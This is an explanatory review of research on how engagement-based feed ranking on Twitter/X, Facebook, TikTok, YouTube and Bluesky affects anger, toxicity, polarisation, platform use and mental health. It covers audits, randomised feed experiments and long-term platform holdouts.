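X has since replaced most of this ranking system, so the results describe Twitter as it was in early 2023. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The last column gives the change in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another.

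| Emotion | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Change in SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | 0.29 | 0.38 | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | 0.39 | 0.49 | +0.23 |
| Happiness expressed by authors | 1.31 | 1.33 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Anger felt by readers | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Sadness felt by readers | 0.32 | 0.36 | +0.09 |
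| Anxiety felt by readers | 0.35 | 0.40 | +0.12 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |

Tweets in the ranked feed were clearly angrier, though most tweets in either feed expressed little anger. The increase is equivalent to about two in ten tweets moving up one step on the anger scale. Among tweets that participants considered political, expressed anger rose by 0.75 SD, from 1.13 to 1.44.

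About 11.6% of tweets in the ranked feed also expressed anger or hostility towards the other political side, compared with 8.5% in the chronological feed, a difference of 0.24 SD. After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08 SD). The researchers counted every non-political tweet as zero on these measures, so a ranked feed with more politics would score higher even if its political tweets were no more hostile. But anger also rose when they compared only political tweets, so the larger share of politics can't explain that result.

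These results support the negativity argument, with two qualifications. The first is that readers felt happier with the ranked feed, even though its authors expressed no more happiness. On the original scale, readers' happiness rose almost as much as their anger (0.085 points against 0.107). An algorithm that had learned to find tweets that move people would have this effect, since an astonishing photo or a good joke also gets likes, but one that had learned only to exploit negativity would not. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier, reasoning that platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back. They had also wrongly expected readers to feel less angry, sad and anxious.

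Second, the algorithm amplified anger much more than fear. Readers of the ranked political tweets felt angrier than readers of the chronological ones, but no more anxious or sad. The people who wrote the ranked tweets did express somewhat more anxiety (+0.18 SD), but readers may not have shared their worries.

Milli and colleagues' sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general, and answering questions about twenty tweets may have tired participants. The labels still seem reliable, because when the team asked GPT-4 to judge the same tweets from their text, the results agreed in direction with the readers' judgements.

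### What participants wanted to see

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Milli and colleagues counted "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Overall, tweets in the ranked feed scored slightly higher than those in the chronological feed (0.53 versus 0.51, +0.06 SD), but political tweets scored lower in the ranked feed (0.47 versus 0.52, −0.18 SD).

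The algorithm did slightly better than chronological order at giving people what they asked for, except in politics. Even for political tweets, participants answered "yes" far more often than "no" in both feeds. The ranked political tweets were less welcome than the alternatives, but participants did not generally regard them as imposed.

The team then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They kept each person's ten highest-rated tweets out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

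The drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed became less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from opponents. The feed people asked for would therefore have shown them less hostility, but also less of what the other side thinks.

If people still choose attacks on their opponents when asked to consider each tweet, then at least some of their appetite for those attacks is deliberate, which complicates the claim that engagement ranking exploits a reflex. Agan and colleagues found a different pattern on Facebook, where people's considered ratings favoured their own racial group less than the News Feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be a more deliberate preference than favouring one's race or religion. Political favouritism is probably also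 easier to admit to in a survey.

The simulated feed drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking. People might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more. The researchers also tried breaking ties in stated preference in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This reduced hostile tweets much further, without showing people more of their own side than the other feeds did. Since many tweets tied, a company could apply such a rule without overriding anyone's stated preference.

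### Which accounts gained

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to study which accounts benefited from the ranking. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of them saw each account in each feed.

News organisations appeared in far fewer participants' ranked feeds than chronological ones. The Associated Press, for example, appeared in the chronological feeds of 52 participants but in the ranked feeds of only 12. Ranking showed more participants posts from provocative commentators and from Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier. His account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones.

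Efstratiou and colleagues then used a language model to find tweets that stirred up conflict. Accounts that posted more of these gained viewers in the ranked feed. At the same level of conflict, accounts that posted more about politics lost viewers. The largest gains went to accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning and neutral ones, but they had no advantage over neutral accounts after the researchers controlled for posting style, verification status and Musk's attention.

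The analysis can't show that Musk's attention caused the gains, because Musk may have replied to accounts that were already becoming popular. It also explains only about a quarter of the variation between accounts. But it does show that the period was unusual. An audit of Twitter in February 2023 measured the combined effect of engagement ranking and whatever was boosting Musk's account, so some of the extra anger may have come from accounts Musk interacted with.

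### Toxic tweets in another audit

Bouchaud and colleagues studied 463 volunteers on French Twitter at around the same time, using a different baseline. They compared the tweets that appeared on a person's screen over several weeks with everything that the accounts the person followed had published. Their measure for any kind of tweet was

amplification = (share of that kind shown) / (share of all tweets shown) − 1

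If the feed shows 10% of all tweets from followed accounts but 15% of the toxic ones, it amplifies toxic tweets by 50%. The baseline includes all tweets from followed accounts, so it doesn't rely on those from the last few minutes, but frequent posters still dominate it.

| Kind of tweet | Amplification |
| --- | --- |
| Toxic (insults, threats or obscenities) | +48.7% |
| Negative in tone | +5.8% |
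| Positive in tone | +2.0% (could be zero) |
| Neutral in tone | −8.7% |

About 2.2% of tweets from the accounts people followed were toxic, so amplification of 48.7% raises the share to about 3.3%, or roughly one more toxic tweet per hundred. In this audit, the algorithm amplified toxic tweets much more than ordinary negative ones. It also amplified emotional tweets more than neutral ones, but negative tweets only slightly more than positive ones.

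The most likely reason is that toxic tweets received more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, and Twitter's formula at the time weighted replies heavily. But the ranking favoured other properties more strongly than toxicity. Tweets from people in the same small community as the user, such as fans of the same hobby, appeared about twice as often as expected from their numbers. So did tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers.

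Amplification rose with a tweet's reply rate up to a point, but tweets with the highest reply rates appeared 97% less often than expected. This seems to contradict the idea that Twitter's ranking favored tweets that draw replies. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter was making room for newer discussions. Low exposure may instead have caused the high reply rates. If the algorithm rarely shows a tweet, the people who see it are mostly the author's friends, who are more likely than strangers to answer. The researchers calculated the rates weeks after the tweets were posted, so they can't separate the two explanations.

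### A smaller share of abuse, but more of it

An earlier study of Twitter, Bandy and Lazovich's *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (2023), found nearly the opposite. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept about 1% of all accounts on the old chronological feed as a control group (*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, 2021). Using data from November 2021, Bandy and Lazovich compared how much ranked and chronological feeds exposed people to abusive posts that did not break Twitter's rules, such as insults and targeted cursing. These posts made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw in ranked feeds, but people with ranked feeds saw more posts altogether, so they also saw more abusive ones.

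Ranking can lower the share of abusive posts in a feed and still expose users to more abuse if it also leads them to see more posts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user with a chronological feed sees 60 posts a day, of which 5% are abusive, and a user with a ranked feed sees 100, of which 4.5% are abusive. The first user sees 3 abusive posts a day, and the second sees an average of 4.5.

Most audits, including Milli and colleagues', compare equal numbers of posts, so they measure only the share of each kind of post. They would miss any harm engagement ranking does by keeping people scrolling. An audit of ten posts per feed can't detect that one user stops after sixty posts and another after a hundred.

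A third quantity is the number of abusive posts people write. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform* argues that a dispute about hate speech on X may come from confusing the number of hateful posts people write with the number they see. Researchers counted more hateful posts after Musk bought the company, while Musk claimed that people were seeing fewer of them. Both could be right, because a platform can demote posts without deleting them. Outsiders can't check, because X has not shared the data on views.

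### How penalties can reverse the result

A large enough quality term removes the engagement advantage of abusive posts, but only those the platform detects. Suppose an abusive post has a predicted engagement score 20% higher than a comparable calm one. If the platform detects the abuse and cuts the post's score by 30%, its score falls to 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of the calm post's, and it ranks below it. A contemptuous post with no rude words might be just as engaging but escape the penalty and keep its 20% advantage. The feed would then show less abuse and more contempt than a chronological one.

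Twitter had such a tool, a model trained to recognise marginally abusive tweets in English, and used it to make those tweets ineligible for amplification. This could explain why Bandy and Lazovich found a smaller share of abuse in ranked feeds, while Milli and colleagues found more anger. Most angry tweets are not abusive, so a penalty for abuse would not affect them.

It explains Bouchaud and colleagues' result less well, because the penalty should have caught insults and threats. Twitter may have weakened its penalties after Musk took over in October 2022, or its model may have worked worse on French tweets. The two studies also used different classifiers and baselines. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these mattered most.

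Cunningham says that platforms penalize both low-quality posts and "sensitive" ones, such as nudity, abuse and extreme politics. Penalizing low-quality posts such as clickbait and misleading headlines tends to improve retention. Penalizing sensitive posts often reduces use of the platform, but companies do it anyway, partly from a sense of duty and partly because such posts cause trouble with advertisers, app stores and regulators. If Cunningham is right, companies can suppress upsetting material, and outside pressure has a large effect on whether they do.

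Political posts on Facebook and Instagram may be another case. Cunningham reports that when Meta gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, in a trial described in the next section, the share of political posts rose by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. Ranking had evidently been reducing that share. Penalties on political posts could be the reason, but so could the fact that news outlets and campaigns post often, since a chronological feed shows more from frequent posters.

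*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found a similar trade-off on X, where the ranked feed contained less news than the chronological feed, but of higher quality. Researchers recorded every tweet that scrolled into view on participants' screens for a week, then randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds. The finding fits with the Associated Press losing viewers in early 2023, but not with the idea that ranking always replaces good sources with bad ones. It is unclear whether X's ranking still favours anger, because Epstein and colleagues' later audit measured values instead.

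### TikTok and YouTube

On TikTok, researchers mostly use fake accounts run by programs, known as sockpuppets. A researcher can create two accounts that differ in one respect and compare their feeds. But the algorithm responds to behaviour, and a program may not behave like a person, so these feeds may differ from what real users see.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used 68 such accounts, most of them in September 2025 and the rest in January 2026. They assigned each account an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and usually a side to take. Each account first searched for videos on its topic, then spent 9 or 15 days on TikTok's main feed. A language model checked each video's transcript against the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end,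 liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

The researchers compared the contested topics, vaccines and climate change, with cooking. TikTok personalised feeds much more strongly towards cooking, and tended to move users away from topics associated with misinformation. If its algorithm favoured divisive videos as such, an account with interests in both vaccines and cooking should instead have received more and more videos about vaccines.

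US politics was the exception. TikTok reinforced accounts' interest in it and generally recommended videos that matched their side, with an overall drift towards left-leaning videos. Audits around the 2024 US election, summarised by Pecher and colleagues, had found a drift towards right-leaning videos. One of those audits attributed the drift mainly to videos attacking the other party, which is closer to the pattern on Twitter. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events may explain the change in direction. Chance may also have contributed, because they had only four accounts for most combinations of topic, side and viewing pattern.

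Their results are also weak evidence about attention that people give against their will, because the fake accounts liked and bookmarked everything they watched to the end, which gave TikTok clear signals of approval. To test whether an algorithm exploits morbid curiosity, an account would have to linger on upsetting videos without liking any. The neutralising effect does show that TikTok can avoid recommending more of what a user consistently shows interest in, which is the effect a quality term against misinformation would have.

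It is uncertain how long any of these findings hold. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their results stayed valid only briefly. It also warns that the choice of collection method can change the result.

Audit findings on YouTube have also shifted. According to Pecher and colleagues, early audits found that following a chain of recommendations led to more extreme videos, while recent ones found that it led to more moderate and popular videos. A large study of YouTube Shorts started from videos on the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, and found that recommendations quickly moved to entertainment. YouTube may have improved its algorithm, but the early audits' method was also flawed. They followed chains of recommendations, while research cited by Milli and colleagues shows that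 people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

Some researchers studying YouTube use what Efstratiou and colleagues call "counterfactual bots" to separate the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices. One bot copies the behaviour of a real user, and its partner follows the recommendations at random. If the first ends up with more extreme videos than the second, the user's own choices were responsible. The second bot serves as a control, as a chronological feed does on Twitter.

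### An engagement feed built for Bluesky

Bluesky, a Twitter-like social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues built an engagement-based feed there, modelled on those of X and Meta, so they did not have to infer how a company's secret formula worked. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, they gave 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans either this feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed.

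MediaCat's *Taking the megaphone away from social-media loudmouths* reports that a team analysed more than 20 million Bluesky posts and classed only around 6% as toxic, while nearly a quarter used political language. *Detox for Social Media*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, says engagement-based ranking tends to amplify toxic and divisive posts. This is good evidence that the pattern on Twitter in 2023 did not depend entirely on Musk or Twitter's particular code.

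The diversified feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Brady attributes this to limiting the influence of extreme users. But Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the feed also directly demoted toxic posts, along with posts by people who posted very often, so some of the reduction came from demoting toxic posts. A version that demoted only the most frequent posters would show how much of the toxicity came from them.

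## Experiments that switch or edit people's feeds

An audit can show that ranking selects angrier posts, but not whether those posts change people's behaviour or opinions. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, then compare how much they use the platform and what they think. Some trials switch the whole ranking algorithm on or off. Others leave it running and edit its output, for instance by hiding toxic posts.

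### Switching the ranking off

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a large group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. Meta, which owns both platforms, cooperated with the study.

Guess and colleagues found that users who were taken off the ranked feed spent substantially less time on the platforms than users who kept it. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change.

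The chronological feed reduced both incivility and time spent on Facebook, as the negativity argument predicts. But it also changed almost everything else about the feed, so the trial can't show which change made people leave sooner. Untrustworthy content, which critics also accuse algorithms of exploiting, increased while people spent less time on the platform.

The lack of change in political attitudes may mean that ranking does not affect them, or that its effects persist after a platform switches it off.

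### Switching it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that switched the ranked feed on for some people and off for others. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, which for some was the feed they already used, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed before it began.

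The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who did not switch.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
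| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, and switching it off did not move them back. The comparison for switching off included about three times as many people as the one for switching on, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this result to the algorithm's effect on whom people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of those who switched then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. This supports Milli and colleagues' warning that a chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because it partly reflects earlier ranking.

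People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality.

This trial is better evidence about the politics of X's algorithm than about negativity. The ranked feed contained 27% more posts by political activists, 21.5% more by entertainment accounts and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed. The researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by hostility, so the extra engagement could have come from jokes and celebrities as well as arguments.

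### Hiding toxic posts

A more direct test is to remove hostile posts and leave the rest of the feed alone. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 experiment that did this with 742 people, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements. Each participant installed a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of the participants for six weeks, without telling them.

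The extension hid any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten human raters would call toxic. This removed about 7% of posts and comments and reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. In the table, "weak" marks results that are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

| Daily activity on a computer | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
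| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Advertisements offered | −27% | −6% (weak) | Not measured |
| Clicks to open comments | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Likes, posts and reposts | −10% (weak) | No clear change | Slight rise (weak) |

Hiding toxic posts reduced attention signals, such as comment clicks and viewing time, more clearly than approval signals, such as likes. A system trained on attention signals would therefore learn to favour toxic posts much more than one trained on likes.

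Overall, engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations on an index of all these measures. When the researchers accounted for the similarity between one person's behaviour on different days, this effect was significant only at the 10% level, though the effect on Facebook alone remained significant at 5%. The trial also had no group that lost an equal number of random posts, so removing posts of any kind might have caused some of the decline.

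A second experiment, with 4,120 people, avoids that problem. Participants had to transcribe a post and could also click to see its comments, though clicking earned them nothing. Some saw a post declaring hatred of Black people, and others saw the same sentence about Mondays. The racist version made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments. A vulgar insult made them only 2.8 points more likely than a polite version of the same message, a difference that could have been due to chance.

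The researchers then asked how much pay people would want to transcribe 100 more posts. Those who had seen the racist post asked for $0.62 more, on an average of about $13.60, and found the posts less entertaining. This fits the argument that negative material attracts clicks from people who would rather avoid it, but the difference in pay was no longer significant when participants from a pilot study were excluded. People also rated the posts as more entertaining when they included the vulgar insult, so people don't dislike all toxic content.

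### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that edited the ranked X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the editing began.

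The trial lasted ten days, and the first three were a baseline. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts. As *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains, outside researchers have little access to the posts a platform could have shown, so the team took the extra ones from other participants' feeds.

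Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, while seeing more raised both by similar amounts. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey.

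The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in time on X, number of visits, likes or reposts. This is only weak evidence that hostility has no effect on use. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% for controls, and people who saw fewer reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% for controls. Both differences fit the negativity argument, but seven days of edited feeds was probably too short to distinguish a modest effect from chance.

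Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A ranker could therefore show people more hostile posts by promoting political posts in general, without favoring the hostile ones.

### Ranking feeds for other goals

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) reordered people's own X feeds by values such as caring, achievement and novelty rather than by engagement. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could generally distinguish the feed ranked by their chosen values from X's original, though this became harder when they adjusted several values at once.

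The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to their order in X's feeds (average rank correlation of 0.06, Kendall's tau). These experiments show that people can recognise a feed built on their values, but not whether they would use it more or feel better as a result.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured platform use for about six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 desktop users, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. Three of the algorithms came from a competition among researchers.

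| Ranker | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, moral outrage and similar material |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
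| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum |

The five rankers reduced affective polarization by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic and Add News rankers had the largest effects, at just over 0.04 standard deviations each.

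These effects are tiny, and the researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the ten had changed, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The polarization result is less likely to be a false positive, because all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect.

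Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. On X, every ranker except Diverse Approval appeared to increase use.

### Does hostile content raise use?

The trials support a limited version of the premise. The best evidence for it comes from Facebook, where hiding toxic posts reduced viewing time, advertisements and comment clicks. The evidence from Twitter and X is mixed. Hiding toxic posts reduced visits and comment clicks but did not measurably reduce total time, and most of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested increased time spent.

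Differences between platforms explain some of the disagreement. Stray and colleagues used the same rankers in the same months on all three platforms, but found opposite effects on Facebook and X. They conclude that not every platform has reached the point where improving a feed for society must reduce engagement. X's ranking may have been less well tuned to maximize time spent on the platform, or optimized for something else, such as replies.

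The results also depend on what the researchers changed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid comments as well as posts, and people on Facebook and Twitter go to the comments to follow an argument. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the main feed. Most rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge promoted or added material as well as displacing it, so an increase in use could mean that people found the new posts interesting, not that hostile posts had been driving them away.

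The experiments also differ in when they ran and what they used as a baseline. Twitter in 2022 had different owners and a different algorithm from X in 2024, and people may react differently to political posts around an election. Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's ranking with chronological order. The editing trials compared a ranked feed with an edited version of the same feed, which is the comparison a company needs when deciding whether to demote hostile posts.

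### Whether people are better off

Reducing people's exposure to hostility does not necessarily make them happier. The five rankers tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge together had no detectable effect on well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations) when asked about meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting material. Two of the rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, caused most of this decline. The ranker that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen experiences.

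A later trial found that hiding toxic content worsened people's mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and analysed data from 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts from some members of the control group had no effect on their mental health, so missing posts alone do not explain the result.

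The researchers think the filter made people lonelier because toxic posts often come from friends or from people on the user's own political side. Loneliness did rise, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the effect on mental health was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion depends less on personal ties. The finding needs replication because fewer than half of the people who enrolled were in the final analysis, and the researchers added the loneliness questions only partway through the study.

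If the finding holds, it complicates the claim that engagement ranking exploits people by showing them hostile posts. A user might dislike a furious post from a cousin but feel more isolated without it.

### What trials on individuals miss

All of these trials changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while almost everyone those people followed kept their usual feeds. This matters because hostility seems to spread. In the 2022 trial, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, and the average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Their friends would have seen these less toxic posts, but the trial did not measure how the friends were affected.

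When people see less toxicity, they can also write less of it, which further reduces what others see. On Twitter, reducing the toxicity people saw by about three-quarters reduced the toxicity of what they wrote by a quarter, about a third as much. As a rough estimate, if everyone responded in that proportion and saw only posts by other ordinary users, a new ranking that first reduced exposure by 10% would eventually reduce it by about 15% (10 + 3.4 + 1.2 + …). The true figure is probably lower, since much of a feed comes from prominent accounts with their own reasons for being hostile.

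*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India. Users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall, and less because they became choosier about what to share.

Browser extensions also leave the platform's algorithm unchanged. Throughout the 2022 trial, the platforms offered the two groups equally toxic material, because the extension hid posts only after the page had loaded. A company that made the same change itself would retrain its model on the new reactions. The change would also reach people's phones, where they do most of their scrolling.

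In the trial, people who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds spent 1.8 more minutes a day across 38 other websites, mostly social media, which nearly made up for the time they no longer spent on the three filtered platforms. A company that hides toxic posts may therefore lose users' time to its rivals. If its rivals hid them too, users would have less reason to move, and each company might lose less than the trial suggests.

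Trials of a few weeks or months also cannot show whether people would stay on a platform for years, or whether journalists, politicians and other creators would write differently once hostility stopped attracting an audience.

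## Long holdouts in which early engagement gains fade or reverse

Platforms can run much longer comparisons than outside researchers. In a holdout, a company withholds a change from a random group of users for months or years while everyone else gets it. The public has learned the results of a few holdouts from staff, leaks and books. In some of these holdouts, material that raised engagement in the first weeks lowered it later. If threatening posts had the same effect, a company that cared only about keeping its users would have a reason to show fewer of those posts.

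### How a holdout works

Facebook has run one holdout since 2013. When people sign up, the company randomly assigns about 0.5% of them to a group that sees almost no advertisements, and they stay in it for as long as they have the account. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, explain that many platforms also keep a group away from all experiments, to measure what many small changes add up to. (Meta uses the word "holdout" for another practice too, in which it delays action against a sample of rule-breaking posts for up to seven days to see how much its enforcement achieves.)

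After a year, a difference between the two groups combines the immediate effect of what people see today with the effect of what they have learned from months of seeing it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google's search advertising team isolates the learned effect.

The simpler way is to end the test by giving both groups the same version. Any remaining difference must come from their earlier experience. But staff learn nothing until the test is over, which can take months.

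The other method gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, the team picks a fresh random group from the users who normally get the old version and shows them the new version for that day only. It then compares them with users who have had the new version all along. Both groups see the same version that day, so a difference in their behaviour shows what users have learned from the longer exposure.

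Google's team found that running an ordinary test for longer did not work well. The learned effects were often smaller than the swings caused by seasons and by other updates to the system, and the team found it "basically impossible" to correct for those swings statistically.

### Why two weeks can be too short

People may use a new feature out of curiosity, and a test that ends before the novelty wears off will overstate its appeal. Habits can also take time to change. A reader may see dozens of disappointing headlines before clicking on fewer of them, and many more before opening the app less often.

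Hohnhold and colleagues tracked users' willingness to click on ads after ten different changes. In each case it moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate. A similar curve can describe a feed:

effect after *t* days = *D* + *L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

Here *D* is the immediate effect, *L* is the learned effect once it is complete, and *τ* determines how slowly people learn. Suppose that extra clickbait immediately raises activity by 1%, that disappointment eventually lowers it by 2%, and that *τ* is 60 days. (These numbers are invented.)

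| Days since the change | Effect on activity |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.97% |
| 14 | +0.58% |
| 42 | About 0 |
| 90 | −0.55% |
| 365 | −1.0% |

A company that decided on day 14 would launch the change, and would start losing from it about a month later.

Measuring retention instead of clicks would not solve the problem, because the effects are small and retention is noisy. As a rule of thumb, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if each group contains about 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² users. If the standard deviation of users' activity equals its average, detecting a 0.4% change takes a million users in each group, and detecting a 0.1% change takes 16 million.

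Companies therefore try to predict a change's long-run effect from its short-run effects. One method is to fit a line to the early and late results of past experiments. *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation* (Cunningham, 2023) shows that this method can find a relationship where none exists. In 20 simulated experiments, both groups got identical treatment, so every true effect was zero. The early results still appeared to predict the late ones, with a slope of about 0.8.

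This happens because the early and late results come from the same people. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, it will look better both in the second week and a year later. One remedy is to randomly split the users in each experiment into two halves and measure the early result in one half and the late result in the other.

Selection causes a different error. If a team tests a dozen versions and presents the best one, luck probably contributed to its score, so a later measurement will tend to be lower even if users have not changed. Cunningham suggests cutting early estimates by about half at a company where only 20% of comparable experiments give statistically significant results. Some reports of fading gains may reflect only this error. Luck is a poorer explanation for a clear reversal, because correcting for it moves an estimate towards the average effect, which is usually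 near zero, but not far beyond that average.

### Clickbait and tabloid videos

The clearest public example of a reversal comes from Facebook, which gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. According to leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, these users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month and were more active by most other measures. After two years, they were less active than users with the full set of quality terms. Most of the difference came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (websites that exist mainly to show advertisements).

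The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the loss. The comparison may also have changed during the two years. If Facebook kept adding quality terms for everyone else, the two groups' feeds differed more at the end than at the start. In that case, the result would still be good evidence that the quality terms together helped keep users, but weaker evidence that the effect of the original change reversed.

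YouTube saw a similar pattern after it demoted "tabloid-style" and "trashy" videos. Three weeks later, watch time was down 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have counted against the change. Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's search and recommendations, gave these figures for a book by the investor John Doerr. They are more precise than the Facebook figures, but Goodrow had an interest in presenting the decision as a success.

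Goodrow is also a source for YouTube's better-known change of 2012. Until then, his team trained its recommender to maximize clicks. Views surged, but Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes how people often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that retention rose in the long term.

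In this change, which critics of engagement ranking often cite, YouTube only replaced one attention signal with a combination of two. In the two-selves model, watch time can rise because videos are harder to stop watching or because they are padded. The change shows that some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others, but not that people wanted to watch for as long as they did.

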